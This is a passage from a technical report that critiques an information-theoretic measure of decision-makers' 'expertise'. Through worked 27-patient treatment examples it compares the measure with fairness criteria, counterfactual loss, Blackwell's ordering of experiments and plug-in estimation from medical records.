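The left-hand side is the share of the variation in actions that group membership explains among people with the same potential outcomes. It is zero exactly when principal fairness holds. If a policy has a prognostic expertise of 0.9, this kind of unfairness can therefore account for at most a tenth of the variation in its actions, whichever attribute defines the groups.

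If $X_C$ were a protected attribute, the misinformed policy would be very unfair. Among patients in the original example who would gain 1, it treats none of those with an $X_C$ of −1, half of those with 0 and all of those with 1. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) measures such gaps by the largest difference between groups within each stratum, and uses this measure to test whether giving judges a risk assessment makes their decisions fairer. For the misinformed policy, the largest difference is 100 percentage points, the maximum possible. A similar analysis of teachers' advice on school tracks, *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025), uses immigrant status as the protected attribute but treats it as a proxy for socio-economic status.

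The converse fails, because a policy can be fair without being expert. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, point out that a college would satisfy principal fairness by deciding all its admissions by lottery. The lottery has an expertise of 0. The judges in the table do little better, with a prognostic expertise of 0.16 and a predictive expertise of 0.002. Their predictive expertise is so low because they detain half of the people whom detention would stop from offending and also half of those it would cause to offend. This satisfies principal fairness as long as each rate is the same in both groups.

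The two standards also differ in scope. Principal fairness concerns one named attribute, so the misinformed policy satisfies it for any attribute unrelated to the three features. Expertise falls whenever an irrelevant feature sways decisions, whether or not the law protects that feature. Both standards allow a policy to treat groups very differently if their potential outcomes differ. The risk-averse policy in the original example treats only patients with an $X_A$ of 1. If $X_A$ were a protected attribute, every treatment would go to a single group, and the policy would still pass both tests. Both standards also depend on which outcome the analyst chooses. Imai and Jiang note that a policy that is fair with respect to one outcome may be unfair with respect to another, and the same is true of expertise. Even without a success measure, the analyst must therefore judge which consequences matter.

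#### Actual and predicted effects

In the 27-patient examples, anyone who knows the features knows the outcomes, but in practice doctors can only predict them, which is a problem for both standards. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer clinic whose surgeons know how severe each case is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Surgery raises the chance of survival by a third of the severity score, equally for men and women. The surgeons operate on patients with severity above 1/2, who make up half of the total. The rule ignores sex, and no other rule could save more lives with the same number of operations.

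The rule nevertheless violates principal fairness. Among patients whom surgery would save, 7/8 of the men and 1/2 of the women get it. The men are more severely ill on average, so the men whom surgery would save are more likely to be above the threshold than the women it would save. The surgeons can't correct this by treating the people who would benefit, because they can't identify them.

The surgeons do equally badly on predictive expertise. They operate on 3/4 of the patients whom surgery would save and on 45% of the rest, so their score is about 0.04. As with the genetic marker earlier, the score is low even though the surgeons make perfect use of what they know.

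Plecko and Bareinboim replace the actual effect with the predicted one, $\Delta=\mathbb{E}[Y_1-Y_0\mid X]$, which they call the *benefit*. Their criterion of *benefit fairness* is

$$P(A\mid \Delta,G)=P(A\mid \Delta).$$

The surgeons satisfy it, since they base every decision on the predicted benefit. It is the closest of these fairness criteria to predictive expertise, and the same substitution would give the surgeons an expertise of 1. It also has a practical advantage, because researchers can estimate average effects for groups of similar patients from data. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that even with unlimited data, researchers can't in general determine whether a policy satisfies principal fairness, which depends on both potential outcomes at once. Imai and Jiang avoid this problem by assuming that detention never causes anyone to offend, which rules out the backlash stratum. Plecko and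 Bareinboim doubt that the equivalent assumption is reasonable for surgery, which can kill patients.

Benefit fairness leaves open whether the benefits themselves are fair. In the cancer example, women are less ill at diagnosis because they are screened regularly, and under their rule the surgeons operate on 75% of men and 25% of women. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that a hospital that finds this unacceptable could recalculate the women's benefit as if their illness had been as severe as men's. That policy would have less expertise than the original, because its decisions would partly track an outcome that no actual patient faces.

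#### The cost of requiring fairness

Nilforoshan and colleagues show that requiring principal fairness can make everyone worse off. They consider a college whose decision-makers all want more graduates but differ in how much they value diversity. They prove that for almost every distribution of applicants' features and outcomes, any policy that satisfies principal fairness has an alternative that all the decision-makers prefer. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternative produces more graduates and a more diverse class.

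The proof relies on sensible admissions policies setting a threshold for each group. If the groups are treated equally in one stratum, any one group's threshold determines the others, and the number of places then determines them all. Equal treatment in the remaining strata would therefore be a coincidence.

The theorem assumes that applicants' expected value to the college varies continuously, so it doesn't cover the 27 patients. For these patients, treating everyone with a positive effect is optimal and also satisfies principal fairness for every attribute, because each person's effect can be determined exactly from the features. The conflict arises when decision-makers must rely on imperfect signals, such as test scores.

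### Counterfactual loss

Another response to the two-policy example is to keep a success measure but let it take account of what would have happened under the other action. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) call this a *counterfactual loss*. With two actions, it assigns a number $\ell(a;y_0,y_1)$ to taking action $a$ for a person with potential outcomes $y_0$ and $y_1$, and lower numbers are better. A policy's *counterfactual risk* is its average loss,

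$$R=\mathbb{E}[\ell(A;Y_0,Y_1)].$$

A *standard loss* depends only on the action and the outcome that follows it, so it can't distinguish a patient whom a drug saved from one who took the drug and would have survived anyway. Both a counterfactual loss and the expertise formulas can distinguish these patients.

For example, an analyst could assign a loss of $u$ to each patient treated without benefit and $m$ to each patient wrongly left untreated. In the original example, the misinformed policy makes four errors of each kind, for a total loss of $4u+4m$, and the risk-averse policy has a total loss of $6m$. The risk-averse policy is better if a needless treatment is more than half as bad as a missed one. In the variant, the totals are $2u+2m$ and $9m$, so the risk-averse policy is better only if a needless treatment is more than three and a half times as bad as a missed one. This kind of loss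 counts the harm of needless treatment, which was part of the case for the risk-averse policy, but it requires someone to choose $u$ and $m$.

No choice of loss can reproduce the ranking by expertise. A perfect expert and a policy that always does the opposite both have an expertise of 1, so a loss that ranked policies in the same order as expertise would have to give them the same average loss. Suppose a third policy tosses a fair coin for each patient to decide which of the two to follow. Its average loss is halfway between theirs, and therefore the same, but its expertise is 0 because each patient has an even chance of treatment whatever the potential outcomes. The rankings differ because expertise depends on the pattern of decisions as a whole, which average loss can't capture by scoring each decision separately.

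#### Which losses can data reveal?

A counterfactual loss has the same problem as expertise, in that it refers to outcomes that nobody observes. Koch and Imai prove exactly when this matters. Assume that there is overlap and no hidden confounding. Then data can always determine the difference in risk between any two policies if and only if the loss is *additive*. For two actions, this means that it has the form

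$$\ell(a;y_0,y_1)=\omega_0(a,y_0)+\omega_1(a,y_1)+\varpi(y_0,y_1).$$

The first two terms each involve a single potential outcome, and we can learn each outcome's separate distribution from data. The last term may combine the outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the action, so it cancels when we compare policies. Regret, the gap between the best available outcome and the actual one, is a simple case. The best available outcome is the same whatever the doctor does, so ranking policies by average regret gives the same order as ranking them by mean outcome. In the original example, both policies have an average regret of 2/9.

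With only two actions, every additive loss ranks policies in the same way as some standard loss. Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of $u(y)$ to the outcome that happens and $v(y)$ to the outcome that the other action would have produced. Subtracting $v(y_0)+v(y_1)$ from the total doesn't change how policies compare, because that sum is the same for both actions. This leaves $u(y)-v(y)$ for the actual outcome, which is a standard loss.

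The "do no harm" principle from earlier isn't additive, which is why data can't fully determine the best policy under it. If no patient could be harmed, every loss for outcomes such as survival or death would become additive, but there would be no harm for the principle to prevent.

Additive losses become more useful with three or more actions. Koch and Imai consider a judge who can release someone, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. An additive loss can penalize detaining a person who would have stayed out of trouble under supervision or with no restrictions. No standard loss can do this, because the penalty depends on what would have happened under the milder options. They interpret additive losses of this kind as measuring difficulty as well as accuracy, because a good outcome earns more credit when fewer of the alternatives would have achieved it. Expertise, however,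 gives a judge no extra credit for cases in which only one option would have worked, as long as the potential outcomes predict the decisions equally well.

#### Is it coherent to weight harm more heavily?

Some statisticians doubt that a sensible person could hold these preferences. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who has to play the game with one of two guns. The first kills with probability 1/6 and the second with probability 1/7. Anyone would choose the second. But suppose that the first gun is the default, that the guns' results are independent, and that a rule counts a death caused by switching twice as much as a death that switching prevents. Switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/42. Doubling 5/42 gives 10/42, which is more than 6/42, so the rule recommends keeping the more dangerous gun.

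Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same numbers can support a reasonable choice in another setting. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge released them, and 6/7 would do so under cash bail, which may lead to detention. Bail would then prevent a rearrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. A judge who thinks harm from state coercion is worse than an equal failure to prevent crime could reasonably prefer release. They conclude that a counterfactual utility function, like an ordinary one, can suit one situation and be absurd in another.

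Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that context matters and give a medical example. Two snakebite antidotes fail in patients with different genetic conditions, one affecting 1/6 of people and the other 1/7. The probabilities are the same as with the guns, but changing antidotes would kill particular people who would otherwise have lived. For cases like the guns, they propose treating each player's chance of survival as the outcome. Switching then raises everyone's chance from 5/6 to 6/7 and harms nobody. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to extend the utility function to such chances, and that under mild conditions the extended function leads to the same decisions as some standard utility function, so the special concern about harm disappears.

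The distinction matters for expertise too. Nothing about a player predicts which gun will fire, so no choice of gun could show expertise. A doctor, however, could use genetic tests to learn which antidote each patient needs, and so could be a perfect expert.

A separate objection concerns choices among three or more treatments. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three hypothetical ways of managing latent tuberculosis and ranks the possible results from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

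| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 or 5 with equal probability |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 with probability 5/6, 6 with probability 1/6 |

Suppose doctors switch to a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, so the doctors adopt them. Weak antibiotics pass the same test against strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so the doctors end up with a worse option than they started with. The average rank is 3.5 for all three options, so a doctor who went by averages would have no reason to switch.

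Koch and colleagues agree that such circles can arise when the value of an option depends on which other option is on the table. They show that the circles disappear if a single utility function covers the outcomes of all the treatments at once, because each policy then gets one number by which it can be ranked. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't help a hospital that compares treatments two at a time, as clinical trials usually do.

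The comparison between the misinformed and risk-averse policies can still give extra weight to harm. There are only two actions, and every untreated patient has an outcome of 0, so harm is always a negative outcome. An ordinary utility function can give negative outcomes as much extra weight as a hospital thinks they deserve.

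## What a high expertise score does not show

A policy has an expertise of 1 if the potential outcomes determine all its decisions, even if those decisions are harmful or pointless. The table below shows this for the 27 patients whose treatment effect is $X_A+X_B$. It includes two policies that are new in this report, one that treats exactly the patients whom treatment would harm and one that treats patients whose effect is an odd number.

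| Policy | Expertise | Mean outcome | Patients who get the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the effect is positive | 1 | 4/9 | 18 of 18 |
| Treat if the effect is negative | 1 | −4/9 | 0 of 18 |
| Treat if the effect is odd | 1 | 0 | 9 of 18 |
| Risk-averse policy | 1 | 2/9 | 12 of 18 |
| Misinformed policy | 0.16 | 2/9 | 13 of 18 |
| Treat nobody | None | 0 | 9 of 18 |

The last column leaves out the nine patients for whom treatment makes no difference.

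Treating only the patients with negative effects gives the worst possible mean outcome. The odd-number policy treats six patients who gain 1 and six who lose 1 but turns away the three who would gain 2, with no obvious purpose. Yet an observer who knows each patient's effect can predict the choices of both policies as well as those of the best policy. With five possible effects, there are 32 rules that depend only on the effect. Two of them, treating everybody and treating nobody, have no score, and the other 30 all score 1.

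A policy can also score 1 while ignoring the more important feature. Suppose the effect is $3X_A+X_B$, so that the nine combinations of $x_A$ and $x_B$ give nine different effects, from −4 to 4. A doctor who ignores $x_A$ and treats when $x_B=1$ treats patients with effects of −2, 1 and 4. This harms a third of the people treated, and the mean outcome is 1/3 when it could be 10/9. But the doctor's expertise is 1, because anyone who knows a patient's effect can work out $x_B$, and therefore the doctor's choice. Of the 512 ways to divide the nine kinds of patient into treated and untreated, 510 score 1.

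A policy can even get a high score by following a feature that barely affects the outcome. In the original example, a doctor who treats when $x_C=1$ has an expertise of 0, since $X_C$ has no effect on the outcome. If the effect were $X_A+X_B+0.001X_C$, $x_C$ could be worked out exactly from the effect, and the same doctor would have an expertise of 1. Analysts can avoid this by grouping similar effects before calculating the score, but then the score depends on how they choose the groups. If they sort effects only into negative, zero and positive, the doctor who treats when $x_B=1$ in the $3X_A+X_B$ example drops from 1 to 0.12. The doctor who treats only the patients with negative effects still scores 1.

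The opposite problem arises when the best policy is to treat everyone. If the effect is $X_A+X_B+3$, every patient gains between 1 and 5. Treating them all produces a mean outcome of 3, but the formula gives 0/0, as it does for Dr Hale. A doctor who refuses treatment to the three patients who would gain only 1 lowers the mean to 26/9 and scores 1. No number is an obvious replacement for 0/0, because a policy that treats all but one patient in a million scores 1 if the treatment effect determines who is left out and 0 if a lottery does.

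### A ceiling set by chance

A low score can also be misleading because a doctor's expertise is limited by how predictable the patients are, as with the genetic marker earlier. Suppose half of all patients gain 1 from a treatment and half lose 1, and the only clue is a test that correctly identifies the sign of the effect 80% of the time. The best policy is to treat patients who test positive, which gives $H(A)=1$ bit. Knowing a patient's effect leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the decision, so even with the best policy, the doctor's expertise is only about 0.28.

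| Accuracy of the test | Expertise of the best policy |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.71 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

This makes it unfair to compare doctors in different fields by their expertise scores. A second doctor might have a test that is always right but misread 15% of the results. This doctor's decisions would match the sign of the effect 85% of the time, for an expertise of 0.39. That is higher than the first doctor's score, even though the first doctor makes no mistakes in using an imperfect test.

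The in-context variability $C$ doesn't reveal the problem. The flawless doctor makes the same choice for all patients with the same test result, so $C$ is 0 and the bound $E+C\le 1$ allows any score up to 1. A better remedy is to measure expertise against the predicted effect instead of the actual one, as with the cancer surgeons in the previous section. The flawless doctor would then score 1, while the careless doctor, whose test predicts the effect perfectly, would still score 0.39. But the analyst would need to know what each doctor could have predicted, which may be as hard to find out as how skilled they are.

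### Credit for irrelevant features

Hüyük and colleagues want expertise to be high when a policy takes different actions *only because* the potential outcomes are different. Their formula measures whether actions and potential outcomes are associated, which is a weaker condition. A doctor who relies on an irrelevant feature therefore gets credit for expertise if that feature is correlated with a relevant one.

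The misinformed policy uses $X_C$ instead of $X_B$. In the original example, the two are independent and agree in only a third of patients. The next table shows what happens if they agree more often.

| Patients in whom $X_B$ and $X_C$ agree | Expertise of misinformed policy | Mean outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.16 | 2/9 |
| 2/3 | 0.39 | 1/3 |
| All | 1 | 4/9 |

In the middle row, $X_C$ is a copy of $X_B$ in half of the patients and independent of it in the rest. In the last row, the misinformed doctor makes the same decisions as a doctor who understands the treatment, so no measure that uses only actions and outcomes could distinguish them in that population. If both moved to a hospital where $X_B$ and $X_C$ were unrelated, their decisions would differ. The misinformed doctor's expertise would fall from 1 to 0.16 and the mean outcome would halve, although the doctor's beliefs and habits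 hadn't changed. Expertise is therefore a property of a policy and a population together, and a policy that scores high in one hospital may not do so in another.

An experiment by Vollenweider and colleagues suggests that this can happen with real outcomes. They used laboratory data on about a thousand cancer cell lines, including the results of disabling either of two genes. They treated disabling each gene as a treatment and simulated several policies for choosing between the two. One policy imitated a misinformed doctor by using 20 randomly chosen measurements of gene activity, with random weights. As the policy came to depend more heavily on these measurements, its association with the treatment effect rose slightly. Vollenweider and colleagues think the random measurements may have captured some information about the outcomes by chance.

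### The doctor who is always wrong

Vollenweider and colleagues prefer the word "bias" to "expertise" because of policies like the harmful one in the first table. The neutral or negative connotation of "bias" also suits a quantity that makes it harder to predict what would have happened under the other treatment.

They suggest that a different measure, *assignment precision*, may be closer to what people mean by expertise. It is the proportion of patients for whom a policy picks the treatment with the better outcome, as in the last column of the first table. Their simulated policies show why both measures are useful. Each gives the treatment with probability

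$$\pi(x)=\frac{e^{\beta z}}{1+e^{\beta z}},$$

where $z$ can be the patient's treatment effect, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy responds to it. At $\beta=0$, the policy is a coin toss. At $\beta=16$, the highest value they used, it makes almost all the right decisions. Setting $\beta$ to −16 would give a policy with the same bias that makes almost all the wrong ones.

Assignment precision has its own problems. It is a success measure that awards one point for each patient who gets the better option, so it depends on a chosen goal, which Hüyük and colleagues wanted to avoid. It ranks the misinformed policy (13 of 18) above the risk-averse one (12 of 18), and it counts a missed gain of 1 as heavily as a missed gain of 2. It also rewards ignorance when one option is usually better. Dr Hale's rule of never operating, for example, is right for five of the eight patients in the opening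 hospital example.

#### A possible reply

Hüyük and colleagues could reply that a measure must ignore the direction in which choices track outcomes if it is to be independent of goals. Two doctors with identical knowledge would make opposite decisions in every case if one wanted patients to live as long as possible and the other as briefly as possible. A score that reflects only what people know has to be the same for both.

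A student who gets all 50 questions wrong on a true-or-false test almost certainly knows the answers, since the chance of doing so by guessing is about one in a quadrillion. Before anyone can calculate assignment precision, someone has to specify whether higher or lower outcomes are better, because the outcome values alone don't show this. Vollenweider and colleagues give tumour size and progression-free survival (how long patients live without their disease getting worse) as possible outcomes for a cancer dataset. They define the correct treatment as the one with the higher outcome, which is right for survival but backwards for tumour size.

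But the reply only covers doctors who choose badly on purpose. Suppose a laboratory prints the labels on a genetic test the wrong way round, and a well-meaning doctor gives a drug to exactly the patients it harms. This doctor scores 1 despite acting on a false belief. Hüyük and colleagues describe policies based on factually incorrect information as lacking expertise, so by their own account the score should be low. Their formula penalises the mistake of thinking that an irrelevant feature matters, but often does not penalise mistakes about how a relevant feature matters.

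Vollenweider and colleagues' main application, inferring from prescriptions which treatments work, also requires knowing whether the policy tends to choose the better or the worse treatment. They note that a policy that is always wrong also contains information that a statistical model could exploit. This works only for someone who knows that the policy is wrong. Anyone who assumed it was right would recommend the harmful treatment with great confidence.

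#### A weaker requirement

An analyst can rule out the worst policies without choosing a full success measure. One option, which this report suggests, is to require that a patient's chance of treatment never falls as the benefit rises. The analyst must then accept that more benefit is a better reason to treat, but need not decide how much benefit is enough.

In the original example, 30 rules have an expertise of 1, but only four of them meet this requirement. Each of the four treats everyone whose effect exceeds some threshold, so the risk-averse policy is included and the harmful and odd-number policies are not. When the effect is $3X_A+X_B$, only eight of 510 rules meet the requirement. The doctor who treats when $x_B=1$ does not meet it, because that doctor treats patients who would lose 2 and turns away patients who would gain 3.

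The requirement can supplement expertise but not replace it, because the misinformed policy passes, with a chance of treatment that rises steadily with the effect from 0 to 2/3. The requirement also allows a rule that treats six people who would lose 1 and leaves out only the patients who would lose 2. That rule would make sense only if treatment had some further benefit that the outcome didn't measure. The requirement would also be the wrong test for someone like the teacher in the earlier example, who deliberately helps the students with the lowest marks. *Discretion in the Loop* defines expertise more strictly, requiring an adviser's action to help the student, which rules out any harm.

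### Ranking information for every purpose

Another way to avoid relying on one success measure is to consider all of them at once. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, uses this idea to rank sources of information. An experiment here is anything that gives a signal about an unknown state of the world, such as a medical test. Experiment $\alpha$ is *more informative* than experiment $\beta$ if, in every possible decision problem, someone with $\alpha$ can do at least as well as someone with $\beta$. Blackwell credits the definition to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

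The signal from $\alpha$ is at least as good as the signal from $\beta$ for every purpose exactly when $\beta$ is a *garbling* of $\alpha$. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) defines this to mean that someone who has the signal from $\alpha$ could imitate $\beta$ by adding random noise. Such a person never needs $\beta$, because they could always add the noise and act as if they had it. Blackwell's theorem is the harder converse, that if $\alpha$ is at least as good for every purpose, then $\beta$ must be a garbling of it. The 1951 paper proved this for the case of two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the result to any experiment with a finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction with a new proof.

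In the original 27-patient example, a doctor who sees $x_A$ and $x_B$ has better information about outcomes than one who sees $x_A$ and $x_C$. The better-informed doctor could ignore $x_B$, roll a three-sided die in place of $x_C$, and be in the same position as the other. This holds whether the doctors want to maximise the mean outcome, avoid harm, or hurt as many patients as possible. A doctor who wants the highest mean outcome can reach 4/9 with $x_A$ and $x_B$, but at most 1/3 with $x_A$ and $x_C$, by treating when $x_A=1$.

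#### Information that can't be ranked

Many comparisons have no answer if one option must be better for every purpose. Blackwell considers a researcher who knows how common two characteristics are and wants to find out whether they are independent or associated to some specific degree. Suppose 10% of people carry a certain gene and 30% smoke. The researcher can sample carriers, non-carriers, smokers or non-smokers, and then check each person for the other characteristic. Sampling carriers, the rarest group, is best for every purpose, and sampling non-carriers is worst. But neither sampling smokers nor sampling non-smokers is better than the other for every purpose.

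The same thing happens when the treatment effect is $3X_A+X_B$ and a doctor can learn only one of the features. Someone who wants the highest mean outcome should choose $x_A$, which allows a mean of 1, while $x_B$ allows only 1/3. But someone who wants to know whether the effect is a multiple of three would prefer $x_B$, because it alone determines the answer.

Few doctors need to know that, so it is natural to exclude such purposes. *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2022) takes a similar approach, giving conditions under which one experiment is better than another for a broad class of decision-makers, including those for whom higher states favour higher actions. In this example, $x_A$ is better than $x_B$ for anyone deciding whether to treat who values treatment more when its effect is larger. The patients with $x_A=1$ have the three largest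 effects and those with $x_A=-1$ have the three smallest, so no other way of sorting the nine kinds of patient into threes separates good candidates from bad ones more sharply.

#### More bits, less value

Garbling a signal cannot increase the mutual information it carries, so expertise and Blackwell's ordering are related. But Rauh and colleagues show that a signal with more bits can still be less useful. In a medical version of their example, three-eighths of patients have a condition that neither of two drugs affects, three-eighths need drug A and a quarter need drug B. Two tests are available, and each is positive half the time.

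| Test result | Neither drug has any effect | Needs drug A | Needs drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 negative | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Test 1 positive | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Test 2 negative | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Test 2 positive | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Test 2 provides 0.66 bits of information about a patient's condition, and test 1 provides only 0.31. Yet a doctor using test 1 can give half of all patients the drug they need, by prescribing A after a negative result and B after a positive one. A doctor using test 2 can do this for at most three-eighths of patients. Much of the information from test 2 is about which patients neither drug would help, and that has no bearing on which drug to prescribe.

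Mutual information is therefore not neutral between purposes. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) defines a measure of information as valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) describes such a problem for mutual information. A forecaster states a probability for each possible result and receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the result that occurs. A signal reduces the average penalty by exactly its mutual information with the result.

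Other people may also have reason to measure information in bits. *Entropy and the value of information for investors* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2013) shows that, for investors who fear ruin, the reduction in entropy gives a complete ranking of information by what they would be willing to pay for it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that, in general, one experiment is at least as informative as another only if it reduces expected uncertainty by at least as much on every concave measure of uncertainty, of which entropy is one.

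The claim that expertise is independent of any particular success measure is therefore true only of the doctor's goals, because the formula still weighs information as a forecaster with a logarithmic penalty would. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure based on Shannon's work for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach decisions. This way of weighing information suits Hüyük and colleagues, who use prescriptions to learn about treatments, better than it suits a hospital deciding which doctor to employ.

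Blackwell's ordering, however, gives some support for ignoring direction. Rauh and colleagues treat two signals as equivalent if they differ only in their labels. If a doctor's decision is a signal about the patient, then a doctor who is always right and one who is always wrong are equally valuable to an observer who knows which is which.

But the ordering does not justify giving all perfect experts the same score. A doctor who treats one patient in a million, always the one who would benefit most, has an expertise of 1. Each decision conveys about 0.00002 bits on average, so an observer would learn almost nothing from it. In the original example, a doctor who treats everyone with a positive effect conveys 0.918 bits per decision, but also has an expertise of 1 because dividing by $H(A)$ removes the difference.

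### Information held and information used

Blackwell's ordering concerns the information a person has, assuming they make the best use of it, while expertise concerns the information that shows up in their actions. A doctor may have excellent information but use it badly, or may make perfect use of very little.

*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) separates the two for a given loss. In terms of outcomes, let $V$ be a policy's mean outcome, $V_I$ the best mean attainable with the information the doctor has, and $V^*$ the best attainable by someone who has that information and everything else that is relevant. Then

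$$V^*-V=(V^*-V_I)+(V_I-V).$$

The term $V^*-V_I$ is the *information gap*, the loss that even a perfect reasoner with the doctor's information couldn't avoid. The term $V_I-V$ is the *inference gap*, the further loss from not making the best use of that information. If the doctors in the original example see only the features their rules mention, the gaps are as follows.

| Policy | Expertise | Information gap | Inference gap |
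|---|---|---|---|
| Treat if the effect is positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk-averse policy | 1 | 0 | 2/9 |
| Treat if the effect is negative | 1 | 0 | 8/9 |
| Misinformed policy | 0.16 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Treat if $x_A=1$, without seeing $x_B$ | 0.42 | 1/9 | 0 |

Half of the misinformed doctor's shortfall comes from not seeing $x_B$, and the other half from paying attention to $x_C$. If the doctor ignored $x_C$, the inference gap would close and the doctor's expertise would rise from 0.16 to 0.42. But without $x_B$, the mean outcome could not exceed 1/3, however good the doctor's judgement.

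A score of 1 does not generally mean that the information gap is zero, although it does in this table. When the effect is $3X_A+X_B$, a doctor who sees only $x_B$ can do no better than to treat when $x_B=1$. This doctor has an expertise of 1 and an inference gap of 0, but an information gap of 7/9 out of the 10/9 available. So the policy that looked careless earlier may come from a doctor who made the best use of very poor information.

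"Inference gap" is also a misleading name for the risk-averse doctor's loss, because this doctor infers every effect correctly but has a goal other than the highest mean outcome. The gap would disappear if the analyst measured performance against the doctor's own goal. The decomposition can isolate the loss due to missing information, but it can't distinguish poor reasoning from a different goal.

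An analyst also cannot calculate it without knowing what the doctor saw. If the misinformed doctor had $x_B$ on file and never looked at it, the information gap would be 0 and the inference gap 2/9, but every decision would be the same. Decisions sometimes provide enough evidence to compare the value of the information behind them. *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments* (Caplin and Martin, 2021) considers an observer who sees what people decided but not the information they had. It identifies exactly when any information that could explain one set of decisions is worth more than any information that could explain another. A doctor who treats nobody is a hard case for any such method, because that policy is consistent both with knowing nothing about the patients and with knowing everything.

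## What recorded decisions reveal about expertise

Medical records contain only one of each patient's potential outcomes, so Hüyük and colleagues estimate expertise from a model's predictions instead of the real outcomes.

1. Train a model on the records to predict how each patient would do with and without treatment.
2. Subtract one prediction from the other, and sort the patients into bins by predicted effect.
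3. Treat everyone in a bin as having the same effect, and apply the formula for predictive expertise.

For prognostic expertise, each bin holds patients with similar pairs of predictions. The resulting estimate is called a *plug-in estimate* because it uses predictions in a formula meant for the true values.

The width of the bins affects the estimate of expertise. Suppose a doctor chooses treatments by coin toss for several thousand patients, and an analyst makes the bins so narrow that each holds two people. In half of the bins the two patients get different treatments, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and in the other half they get the same treatment, which leaves none. The average is 0.5 bits, so the doctor's estimated expertise is 0.5 when it should be 0. Wider bins avoid this problem but may hide differences between patients that a doctor acts on.

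Another difficulty is that no model can predict the part of a treatment effect that is due to luck. The doctor in the previous section relies only on a test that identifies the sign of the treatment effect 80% of the time. If this doctor follows the test for 99% of patients, the definition gives an expertise of 0.27. But a model can predict only the average effect for each test result, so the bins will separate positive tests from negative ones, and the plug-in estimate will be about 0.92. The estimate compares decisions with the predictable part of the effect, which is arguably fairer to the doctor but can be far from the quantity in the definition.

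### Choosing a method by estimated expertise

Hüyük and colleagues wanted these estimates mainly to help analysts choose a method for estimating treatment effects. They tested this use on simulated data, where they knew each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. The data combined measurements of 100 genes from a cancer database with invented outcomes. They randomly picked 40 genes to affect the outcome equally with or without treatment, 40 to affect it differently depending on the treatment, and 20 to have no effect. Some simulated doctors favoured patients with large treatment effects, with varying amounts of randomness and with up to 20 of the relevant genes swapped for irrelevant ones. Others used only genes unrelated to the treatment effect, and so had no predictive expertise.

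The methods differ in how they use the doctors' choices. The baseline is a neural network that predicts both outcomes and takes no account of how doctors choose. A *balancing* method summarises each patient in a way that makes it hard to tell who was treated. An *action-predictive* method looks for features that help predict the doctor's choice. Hüyük and colleagues' procedure estimates both kinds of expertise, then uses the action-predictive method if predictive expertise is more than half of prognostic expertise, and the balancing method otherwise. The table gives the typical error in the estimated treatment effect (the root mean squared error).

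| Method | Doctors with predictive expertise | Doctors without it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.784 | 1.483 | 1.134 |
| Balancing | 0.936 | 1.439 | 1.188 |
| Action-predictive | 0.751 | 1.495 | 1.123 |
| Chosen by estimated expertise | 0.751 | 1.439 | 1.096 |

The procedure picked the better of its two methods for each kind of doctor, but this reduced the average error by only about 3% relative to the baseline. When Hüyük and colleagues made the outcomes depend non-linearly on the genes, there was no gain, with an error of 0.356 against 0.354 for the baseline. The procedure still identified which kind of expertise the doctors had, but balancing was no longer the best method for doctors without predictive expertise, perhaps because Hüyük and colleagues had set up all the methods for linear outcomes. Identifying the kind of expertise in a dataset therefore helps only if the analyst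 also knows which method suits it.

Vollenweider and colleagues could not reproduce one of the original results, that errors grow sharply as doctors rely more on irrelevant genes. They report that Hüyük and colleagues confirmed a mistake in the code, and that in the corrected experiment the error stays nearly constant. The averages in the table include datasets of this type, so the mistake may have affected them too.

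Vollenweider and colleagues' own simulations are less encouraging about learning from experts. In their cancer-cell data, every model got worse at recommending treatments as the simulated doctor went from choosing at random to almost always choosing correctly. With the most expert doctor, the models' recommendations were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The action-predictive model outperformed the others only when the doctor was fairly good, and by then the doctor's decisions were already better than any model's recommendations. Training a model to copy the doctor would have worked better at that point.

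This is a problem for the plug-in estimate because it uses predictions from the same kinds of model, and those predictions are least reliable when the doctor's choices follow the treatment effect most closely.

### Expertly targeted action

The plug-in estimate also assumes that the records include everything the doctor took into account. Yet one reason to employ people is that they notice things that never reach a database. In one case from *Discretion in the Loop*, a college student told an adviser about a health condition that made long walks difficult, and the adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. An algorithm given only grades and test scores would have had no basis for doing this.

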